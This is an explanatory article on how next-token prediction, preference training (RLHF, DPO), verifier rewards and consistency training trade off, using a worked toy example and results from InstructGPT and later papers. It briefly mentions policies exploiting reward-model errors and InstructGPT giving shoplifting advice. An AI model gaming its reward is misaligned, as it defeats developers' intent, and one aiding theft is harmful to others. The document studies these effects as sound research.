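# Trade-offs between next-token prediction, human preferences and consistency in training generative models

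## What each training objective rewards

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. The best-known kind is the language model, which takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers choose a training objective, which is a formula that scores the model's output, instead of writing rules for the probabilities themselves. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model step by step until the score stops improving.

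Most language models are trained on several objectives. In pretraining, the model learns to predict existing text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. Developers first train the model on example answers, then train it to give answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks, and sometimes to give compatible answers to related questions. The best possible model under one objective is generally not the best under another, as a very small example can show.

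Suppose the training text contains many answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Half are "Sydney" (A), which is wrong, 30 percent are "Canberra" (B), and 20 percent are "The capital is Canberra" (C). These percentages are invented, but text from the internet does contain common mistakes, and a model trained on that text learns them too.

### Predicting the next token

The usual pretraining loss is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually follows. Lower is better. For the Australian question it is simplest to treat a whole answer as one unit. If q(y) is the share of answer y in the text and p(y) is the model's probability for it, then

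cross-entropy = − Σ q(y) log p(y),

where the sum runs over the three answers. A model that reproduces the shares exactly, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has a cross-entropy of 1.03 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Papers often give the exponential of this number, the perplexity. Here it is 2.8, which means that the model is as uncertain as somebody choosing among 2.8 equally likely answers.

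No model can do better on this text. A model that leans towards the most common answer, with probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, scores 1.05. One that is certain of "Sydney" scores infinity, because it assigns zero probability to other answers that occur. In statistical decision theory, a scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. It is proper if, on average, no forecast scores better than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. Cross-entropy is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed, and it is strictly proper.

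Other strictly proper rules exist, such as the Brier score, which uses squared differences. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that cross-entropy dominates because the logarithmic rule is the only one that depends solely on the probability of the outcome that occurred. The others need the whole distribution, and no computer can sum over every possible text. Shao and colleagues instead applied the other rules one token at a time, so that each sum covers only the vocabulary. They trained translation and summarisation models this way, and fine-tuned two LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Changing only the loss substantially improved the generated text. Since all these rules have the same optimum, the gain suggests that real models stop well short of it, and that the path training takes towards it also matters.

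A strictly proper rule rewards a model for matching the probabilities in the text, whether or not the text is true, so the ideal predictor in the example answers "Sydney" half the time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually the first step of post-training, continues next-token training with the same loss on good answers written by people or other models. If the new examples contained only B and C, in the old ratio of three to two, the optimal probabilities for A, B and C would become 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

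By the chain rule of probability, the probability of an answer with many tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. During training, those earlier tokens always come from the real text, even where the model would have written something else. This method is called teacher forcing and goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989). In use, the model has to continue from its own earlier output. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) warns that the model may then behave erratically, particularly after a token that never appeared in that position during training.

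In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning a task at all. They consider this more serious than the accumulation of errors during generation, where a 1 percent chance of error at every token gives a more than 86 percent chance of at least one error within 200 tokens. A model with that error rate has learned the task, and a wrapper that checks for errors and backtracks could still get the right answer from it.

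They tested this on a star-shaped graph, with several paths running outwards from a central node. The model receives the list of edges, the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal. The problem is trivial when worked backwards from the goal. But in training the model also receives the true path so far, so it learns to predict every step after the first by looking up the single edge that leaves the current node. The first step, the only one that involves a choice, then gets too little training signal to be learnable. A Transformer (the standard language-model architecture) and Mamba (a rival design) both failed on new graphs of the same kind. Training the model to predict several tokens ahead, without the true path in view, fixed the failure in some settings. The chain rule guarantees that some next-token predictor solves this problem perfectly, so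 the failure occurs because training with true prefixes does not reach the objective's optimum.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, while hardly anyone can write a formula for a good answer. Annotators see pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the preferred one in each pair scores higher.

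The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds it from a hidden strength, a positive number that belongs to each answer: the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another is the strength of the first divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength is the exponential of a score r, the chance that i beats j becomes

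P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(rⱼ − rᵢ)).

If "Sydney" has a score of 0 and both Canberra answers have a score of 1, the formula predicts that annotators prefer B to A 73 percent of the time and split evenly between B and C. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 10, 11 and 11 would give the same result. Some datasets also let annotators declare a tie, which *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning models of an environment from preferences, codes as 0.5.

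To fit the scores, developers minimise the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all the comparisons. This is again cross-entropy, with its strictly proper scoring rule, but the model now predicts an annotator's choice instead of text. A perfect reward model would therefore accurately forecast what annotators pick, whether their reasons are good or bad. If they liked full sentences, C would score above B. Annotators also disagree with each other. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite agreement rates between annotators of 68 and 72 percent in two early RLHF projects. A single score per answer doesn't show the reasons for disagreement in the remaining 30 percent or so.

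### Why reward alone leads to a single answer

The second half of RLHF tunes the language model to score well under the reward model. The simplest objective would be the expected reward, Σ p(y) r(y), which is the average score of answers sampled from the model. This sum rises linearly as probability moves from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one, so it is highest when only the top-scoring answers have any probability.

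Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. If one answer has the highest reward, the optimal model gives that answer every time. In the Australian example, B and C tie, so any split between them is optimal, including B alone or C alone. If C's reward were lowered to 0.99, the optimal model would give only B. Collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues argue that nobody would want such a model, because it could produce only the single best text. They add that in practice collapse appears as less fluent and more repetitive output, in tasks from translation to code generation.

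Unlike expected reward, cross-entropy contains a logarithm that makes the loss grow without limit as the model's probability for something that occurs approaches zero. This keeps probability spread out.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y)), where p₀ is the reference. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The objective becomes

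Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) ).

The weight β sets how heavily the model is penalized for diverging from the reference model. When β is small, the reward has a strong influence on training. Most implementations give the reward once, at the end of the answer, but apply the penalty at every token in proportion to the difference between the trained and reference models' log-probabilities, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

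The second reason for the penalty, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives first, is that a model trained to score well will exploit the reward model's errors. The scores become less reliable as the model's answers move further from those that annotators compared. A better reward model would reduce this exploitation but would do nothing to prevent collapse.

The best p under this objective has an exact formula, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Fix a prompt. Add a term λ(Σ p(y) − 1), which holds the probabilities to a total of 1, and set the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

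r(y) − β( log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Solving for log p(y) gives log p₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

p(y) = p₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers and brings the total back to 1. In words, multiply the reference probability by exp(reward/β) and renormalise. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the same result from another side. For any model p, the value of the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of p from the formula's distribution. A divergence is never negative, so no model does better than the formula.

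With the base model as reference and β at 0.5, the factor exp(1/0.5) is 7.39. "Sydney" keeps its weight of 0.5, while B rises from 0.3 to 2.22 and C from 0.2 to 1.48. Dividing by the total weight of 4.19 gives probabilities of about 0.12, 0.53 and 0.35. The tuned model answers the question far better, with expected reward up from 0.50 to 0.88, but it predicts the original text markedly worse, with cross-entropy up from 1.03 to 1.46 nats and perplexity from 2.8 to 4.3. Neither bad data nor poor optimisation caused this, since the optimiser found the exact optimum.

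At this β, the penalty also makes collapse score worse than leaving the base model unchanged. The optimum scores 0.72 (a reward of 0.88 minus a penalty of 0.16), and the unchanged base model scores 0.50. A model that always outputs "Canberra" gets the full reward of 1, but its penalty for distance from the reference is 0.60, so it scores 0.40.

| β | Probabilities of A, B and C | Expected reward | Cross-entropy on the original text (nats) |
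|---|---|---|---|
| no tuning | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.38, 0.37, 0.25 | 0.62 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.12, 0.53, 0.35 | 0.88 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.60, 0.40 | almost 1 | 5.34 |

Cross-entropy rises faster as reward increases. The first 0.12 of reward adds only 0.03 nats, because cross-entropy is almost flat around its minimum, but the last 0.12 adds nearly 4. A developer who stops early may therefore see hardly any loss of predictive ability, while training for the last small gains in reward may cause a large loss.

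### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues noticed that the formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a belief in light of evidence. The reference model corresponds to the prior (the belief before the evidence), exp(reward/β) to the evidence, and the tuned model to the posterior (the updated belief).

In the example, the correspondence with Bayes' rule is exact. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives "Sydney" −1 and the other two answers 0, and it doesn't change the resulting distribution because Z absorbs the constant. Then exp(reward/β) is 0.135 for "Sydney" and 1 for the others, and these numbers can be read as the probability that each answer would count as acceptable. Updating the prior of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by Bayes' rule, given that the answer was acceptable, produces 0.12, 0.53 and 0.35 again. B and C keep their ratio of three to two because the evidence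 doesn't distinguish between them.

On this reading, the KL penalty makes the problem one of matching a target distribution and is more than a patch on reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for tuning language models at all. They point out that maximising reward without the KL penalty leads to degenerate models, whereas methods that minimise a divergence without using reinforcement learning work well. They also conclude that choosing the target and reaching it are separate practical problems. A developer can approach the same kind of target by training the model, or by leaving it unchanged and discarding bad outputs as they appear.

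The paper concedes that the theory gives little help in choosing β. The theory also doesn't explain why reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments.

According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the KL penalty only counteracts a pressure towards mode collapse that comes from expected reward itself, and developers have to tune it carefully to prevent collapse. The paper proposes dividing the reward of an outcome by its probability, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their reward. The KL penalty can then be used just to keep the model near its pretrained behaviour.

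A real network may also be unable to represent the posterior exactly. Methods with the same theoretical optimum can then produce different models, because the method determines which errors the network makes. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* that RLHF minimises the divergence in the direction that favours concentrating on the main peaks of the target. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which in their analysis spreads probability over the whole target, including the gaps between its peaks.

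### Rewards from a checker

For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right, either by running unit tests on the code or by comparing the final number with the known solution. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with the result of this check, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, so expected reward equals accuracy. If the rewards in the Australian example came from a checker that searches the answer for the word "Canberra", the tuning raised accuracy from 50 to 88 percent.

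Because there are only two possible scores, models usually tie for the maximum. Any model that gives only correct answers earns it, whether it produces a thousand different solutions or repeats one. The KL penalty breaks the tie. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference restricted to correct answers, with the ratios between their probabilities unchanged. In this example, it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0 and the two correct answers 0.6 and 0.4. Of all models that are always correct, the filtered model is the closest to the reference. But like any model that is always correct, it has infinite cross-entropy on the original text, because half of that text says "Sydney" and the model gives that answer zero probability.

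The filtered model is also hard to reach through training. Dymetman argues that a network unable to represent it exactly will trade fidelity for accuracy when β is small. In his example, three of five possible answers are correct. One candidate model is right 93 percent of the time and stays very close to the filtered model. Another is right 98 percent of the time but puts nearly all its probability on one answer. The second scores better on the objective once β is small enough. The argument rests on theory and toy cases, but it is consistent with the loss of output diversity that several groups have measured after RLVR. Some recent training recipes drop the KL penalty entirely, so their objective does not distinguish between equally accurate models.

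Dymetman also suggests that developers think in terms of a target accuracy, since β means little by itself. In the Australian example, a β of 0.5 corresponds to a target of 88 percent, and a target of 95 percent would require a β of about 0.34.

### Agreement between a model's own answers

The remaining objective needs neither text nor annotators nor a checker. Consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with itself. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the many versions of it as one formula:

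consistency loss = average of d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ).

Here x is a prompt, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it or of drawing an answer. The function f picks out what to compare, and d measures the distance. A developer has to choose all of these, and the choices determine what kind of agreement the training enforces. For example, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) pairs a plain question with the same question plus an irrelevant cue, such as the user's own guess, and compares either the model's outputs or its internal activations.

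The consistency loss does not depend on which answer is correct. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and then "Which city is Australia's capital?", and the loss is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which runs from 0 to 1. A model that is certain of "Sydney" both times has a loss of 0. A model that is certain of "Canberra" the first time and "Sydney" the second has a loss of 1, although it is right half the time. Lowering the loss would improve the second model only if it came to answer "Canberra" both times, but agreeing on "Sydney" would lower the loss just as much. In practice, developers rely on the model being right more often on one version of the question, usually the one without a misleading cue, and train its answers to the other version towards those answers.

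Whether consistency conflicts with next-token prediction depends on what f compares. If f compares whole distributions, the base model can also have zero consistency loss, as long as it gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under both wordings. If f compares single sampled answers, the same model's two answers differ 62 percent of the time, and the loss reaches zero only if the model always gives one fixed answer, the same collapse that the unpenalised reward causes.

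Nearly all the evidence on these conflicts comes from language models. Image generators tuned on people's preferences face the same conflict, because rewarding pleasing pictures draws the model away from the range of pictures it learned from. In image generation, the term "consistency models" refers to a different kind of consistency. These models learn to turn random noise into a picture in one or a few steps, and the consistency is between different points on the path from noise to the same picture.

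The first five of the nine cases cover preference training: InstructGPT, direct preference optimisation, preferences during pretraining, Olmo 3 and the GPT-4o update. The other four cover calibration, code, the reversal curse and consistency training.

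## InstructGPT: adding next-token training back into preference training

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made in 2022 by training GPT-3, its large base model, on human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Preference training made the models much more useful to OpenAI's customers, but also made them worse at several standard tests. The paper called this loss an "alignment tax" and made the term widely known. To counter it, the researchers added next-token prediction back into the preference training.

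### Three stages of training

About 40 contractors supplied the human data. For the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 examples. The next-token loss on held-out answers stopped improving after one pass through the data, but the team made 16 passes because the reward model's scores and the human ratings kept rising. The best stopping point therefore differed between next-token prediction and human preference even before any reinforcement learning.

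In the second stage, contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting pairs. This stage used about 33,000 prompts. In the third stage, the team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to tune the language model against this reward model, with the usual KL penalty. The 31,000 prompts for this stage all came from customers.

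The team trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest one to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and still 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Tuning the largest model with reinforcement learning took less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

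### The losses on public benchmarks

Ouyang and colleagues found the clearest losses on four benchmarks. SQuADv2 contains questions about passages, including some that the passages don't answer. DROP contains questions that require counting or comparing numbers in a passage. In HellaSwag, the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. The fourth benchmark is translation from French to English. The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt includes worked examples. "PPO" is ordinary RLHF, and "PPO-ptx" is RLHF with the added next-token term, which OpenAI called InstructGPT.

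| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1, word overlap with the correct answer) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (percent correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French–English translation (BLEU, phrase overlap with a reference translation) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Ordinary RLHF lowered scores by almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and more than 13 on translation. But on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, the PPO model scored 71 percent, compared with 61 percent for GPT-3.

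The size of the tax depends heavily on how it is measured. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and the PPO model 13.1. The tax is about 14.5 points measured from GPT-3, but only 2.7 measured from the SFT model, which is how *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines it. With examples, the SFT model scored slightly above GPT-3, so it had clearly not lost the ability to answer. Without them, it probably phrased its answers differently, and extra words lower the F1 score.

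These benchmarks also cover a small part of what people used the models for. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of customers' prompts, compared with 57 percent for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues still had reason to care about the losses, because if alignment makes a model less capable, developers have an incentive to use unaligned models instead.

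### The PPO-ptx objective

PPO-ptx training maximises

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of log p(z).

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's own answers y. The square brackets contain the penalised reward from the previous section, and the reference p₀ is the model before reinforcement learning.

The last term, weighted by γ, is new. In it, z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log p(z) is the model's log-probability for that text. The average of log p(z) is the negative of the cross-entropy, so raising it is the same as continuing to pretrain. InstructGPT used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8.

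Each training step computes one update from the reward and another from pretraining text, then adds them. The team used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. With four, the next-token loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training. In early trials, 32 examples gave better human ratings but made training several times slower.

### What the added term recovered

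In the setting shown in the table, the largest model trained with the next-token term regained all the performance it had lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of what it had lost on DROP and translation, and it overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Without worked examples, it was still 4 to 5 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and translation, and it regained only 2 of the 14.5 points it had lost on DROP. Human preferences hardly changed, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than the PPO models on prompts written for the older GPT-3 models.

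Adding next-token training also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. The largest GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers 25 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the PPO model and 69 percent for the PPO-ptx model. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the figures were 19, 52 and 29 percent, so adding next-token training removed most of the gain from preference training.

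The Australian example shows how this could happen. A β of 0.5 reduced the probability of the wrong answer, "Sydney", from 50 to 12 percent. Adding a next-token term on the original text with γ = 1 would raise it back to 35 percent, because the answer is "Sydney" in half of that text. The added term works best when the pretraining text and the customers' prompts are about different things, since the model can then satisfy both terms. The TruthfulQA scores fit this explanation but don't prove it.

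### Why a larger KL penalty did not help

Ouyang and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β and leaving out the pretraining text, with the pretrained GPT model as the reference. They raised β as far as 2.0, 100 times its usual value, but scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. By contrast, a γ of 20 or more restored the scores on both benchmarks and reduced the reward only slightly.

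The likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts. The same weights also handle all other text, where the model can change without penalty. Raising β restricts the model on customers' prompts, where the developers want it to change, and protects its behavior on other text only indirectly. The next-token term applies to a broad sample of text and leaves the answers to customers' prompts mostly free to change.

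PPO-ptx still needs the KL penalty. Human ratings were best with the penalty's coefficient, β, at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 or 2. The benefit also faded with more training. When the team trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less than fine-tuning?

The alignment tax is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns a new task. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should cause less forgetting than SFT, because it samples answers from the model and shifts probability among them, whereas SFT can train the model on answers it would almost never write.

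InstructGPT's results don't generally support this. In the table, the PPO model lost far more than the SFT model on SQuADv2, DROP and translation. It lost less only on HellaSwag, where this was true at all three model sizes. However, the comparison is not a fair test, because the SFT model had made 16 passes through the example answers, while the PPO models started from a different SFT model, trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The PPO models then went through reinforcement learning on other prompts.

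Training on a model's own answers can cause forgetting. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on conversations (SFT), then repeatedly sampled several of its answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. As the reward rose during this second stage, the model got steadily worse at reading comprehension and translation, while its common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

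Other evidence also complicates the idea that unfamiliar answers cause the damage. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) used DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs. They measured how strongly the starting model already favoured one answer in each pair by comparing the two answers' average log-probability per token. They then sorted the pairs into five equal groups by a risk score based on this difference and trained a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each group. The model trained on the pairs with the smallest differences lost 0.08 points of general ability, and the model trained on those with the largest lost 3.48.

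Kim and colleagues found that pairs matching a strong preference of the model were even riskier than pairs contradicting one, although contradicting pairs should require large changes to the model. In their view, matching pairs teach the model almost nothing new and push an existing preference too far. If they are right, staying close to what the model already favours is no protection by itself.

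None of these experiments isolates the effect of using the model's own samples. A direct test would start both methods from the same model and prompts, train until they had made equal progress on the new task, and then compare what each had forgotten.

### Averaging the weights

PPO-ptx requires the original pretraining data, which most developers who adapt somebody else's model don't have. Lin and colleagues tried several remedies that don't need it: stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and penalising changes in the model's output probabilities. All of these reduced forgetting but also lowered reward.

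The best trade-off came from a method that needs no further training. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights afterwards, the averaged model has the weights

(1 − α) θ₀ + α θ,

where α lies between 0 and 1. For almost any given level of reward, this model had forgotten less than the models produced by the other methods. Lin and colleagues also tested replay, which mixes pretraining text into the tuning much as PPO-ptx does. Even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suspect that the replayed text, about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data, covered too little of what the model knew.

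It is surprising that averaging works, because a network's output is not a simple sum of its weights. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified model, in which each network relies on a set of features and every feature sometimes fails. Two networks trained for similar tasks use partly different features. The averaged network can draw on both sets, which are less likely to fail together than either is to fail alone. If the tasks have nothing in common, averaging doesn't help.

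This predicts that averaging should work best in the early layers, where the features are basic ones that every task needs, such as word meanings. Lin and colleagues tested this by averaging one third of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, so part of the alignment tax could be removed without lowering the reward.

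They then gave each third its own α, chosen to maximise the reward while keeping the mean of the three values fixed. With a mean of 0.2, the formula keeps 80 percent of the old weights. They applied this to Zephyr-7B-β, an open model already tuned with DPO, and had GPT-4 judge its answers against GPT-4's own. The win rate rose from 8.1 to 9.3 percent, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. On a second Zephyr model, the win rate rose only from 11.3 to 11.5 percent. These gains are small, but they took very little extra work, and no measure got worse. Lin and colleagues say that the method reduces the tax without eliminating it.

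### Choosing preference data and rewards

Kim and colleagues kept the training method unchanged and studied which preference data cause the forgetting. Their selection method, BALIGN, gives each pair of answers a risk score with three parts. The first is the starting model's existing preference between the answers, described above. The second is the difference in length, because pairing a very long answer with a short one produces a large update that has little to do with quality. The third is the overlap in vocabulary between the pair and a sample of general test questions. Overlap barely affected forgetting in their experiments, but models learned the preferences better from pairs with little overlap. BALIGN keeps the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest total risk.

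They trained two open models on a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the better answer a higher probability. The results for harmlessness, in percentage points, were:

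| Training data | Llama: ability lost | Llama: preference accuracy gained | Qwen: ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
| Random 5 percent | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| 5 percent chosen by BALIGN | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

For Llama, nearly all of the reduction in lost ability came from using less data. Using a random 5 percent of the data avoided 4.34 of the 5.42 points lost, and BALIGN avoided only another 0.15. BALIGN mainly helped Llama learn preferences better from the same amount of data. For Qwen, selection also considerably reduced the amount of lost ability.

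The study's design limits these results in two ways. Kim and colleagues measured vocabulary overlap against samples from the same general benchmarks they used to measure forgetting, so the method may protect other abilities less well. Preference accuracy is based on the probabilities a model assigns to existing answers, so it can improve without the model writing better answers.

The reward can also be adapted to the type of question. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, replaced the learned reward model with a formula. For open-ended questions, it rewards long answers that stay on topic and don't repeat themselves. For questions with a definite answer, it rewards similarity to a reference answer, regardless of length. They report that treating the two kinds of question differently improved preference ratings while keeping losses on other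 language tasks small. This fits InstructGPT's results, where several of the largest losses were on tests that expect a short, exact answer.

### Trade-offs among values

In all these experiments, the alignment tax is a loss of ability. Some researchers also use the term for conflicts among the values that preference training is meant to instil. For example, a model can become more helpful but less harmless without losing any pretrained skill. The remedies above would not necessarily help with such conflicts, because training on pretraining text can help a model retain a skill such as translating French but doesn't settle whether it should answer a dangerous question.

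InstructGPT had this problem as well. During training, contractors put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because it cared most about those. The trained model also followed harmful instructions. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it offered suggestions. Because it followed instructions better, its behaviour depended more on what the user wanted, and automatic toxicity scores reflect this. The largest InstructGPT model scored 0.20 to GPT-3's 0.23 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but 0.40 to GPT-3's 0.29 when the prompt asked for biased and offensive text.

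Developers can handle such conflicts by mixing data for all the values in one training run, or by training a separate model for each value and combining the weights. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared 3 ways of mixing data with 12 ways of merging models for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The simplest merge takes the weight changes produced by training a common starting model for each value, and adds a weighted sum of them to that model. Unlike Lin and colleagues' averaging, this combines several tuned models and aims to balance their values.

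Merging did better overall. Yang and colleagues' own method filters out changes that look like noise and decides layer by layer how much detail to keep. They report gains of 2 to 5 percent over mixing data and 1 to 3 percent over other merging methods. Merging also lets a developer change the balance between values without training again, though it doesn't determine what that balance should be.

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measure a broader effect, which is how far changing one value also changes others. They asked four models to judge actions in everyday scenarios before and after steering the models towards or away from a value such as security or hedonism. They then computed how strongly the changes in ten values were correlated across scenarios. Steering GPT-4o-mini towards security and steering Qwen3-4B away from power produced the same gain on the intended value,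 0.09 on their scale, but the correlation score was 0.14 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.10 for Qwen3-4B.

Testing only the intended value would miss that difference. But the score counts every coordinated change as a tax, including changes that people would welcome, so a high score indicates poor control more than harm. A high score also doesn't require any forgetting. In most of Chen and Shen's experiments, a few examples in the prompt steered the models, and their weights never changed.

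## Direct preference optimisation: preferred answers that become less likely

The alignment tax described in the previous section mostly affected abilities outside the preference data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also lower the probability of the answers annotators preferred, because its loss compares two answers without setting a target for the probability of either.

### From the penalised optimum to a loss on pairs

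*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning of RLHF. In one of its motivating examples, which resembles "Sydney" in the Australian example, a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers.

Their derivation starts from the optimum of the penalised objective, p(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which turns a reward into a model. Taking logarithms and rearranging turns a model into a reward:

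r(y) = β log( p(y) / p₀(y) ) + β log Z.

Any language model is therefore optimal for a reward that scores each answer by how much more likely the model makes it than the reference does. Computing Z is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels.

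Write y⁺ for the answer that annotators preferred, y⁻ for the other one, and Δ(y) = log p(y) − log p₀(y) for the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the reference. Putting the rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives

DPO loss = log( 1 + exp( −β [ Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻) ] ) ).

DPO uses the same loss as fitting a reward model, but with the language model's own log-probabilities in place of the reward scores. Training needs only a fixed set of preference pairs. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue.

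DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but they constrain the model differently in practice. The KL penalty in RLHF applies to whatever the model writes during training, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the two answers in each pair. If every pair appears with a single label, the DPO loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other.

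### A lower loss with a less likely answer

Suppose β is 0.1 and both answers start with a log-probability of −20. After training, the better answer's log-probability is −25 and the worse one's is −45. Δ is therefore −5 for the better answer and −25 for the worse. The margin in square brackets is 20, and β times the margin is 2. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, although the better answer is now about 148 (e⁵) times less likely. Training that raised the better answer to −15 and lowered the worse one to −35 would give the same loss.

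With a smaller β, the log-probabilities have to move further to reach the same loss. At β = 0.01, a loss of 0.13 requires a margin of 200.

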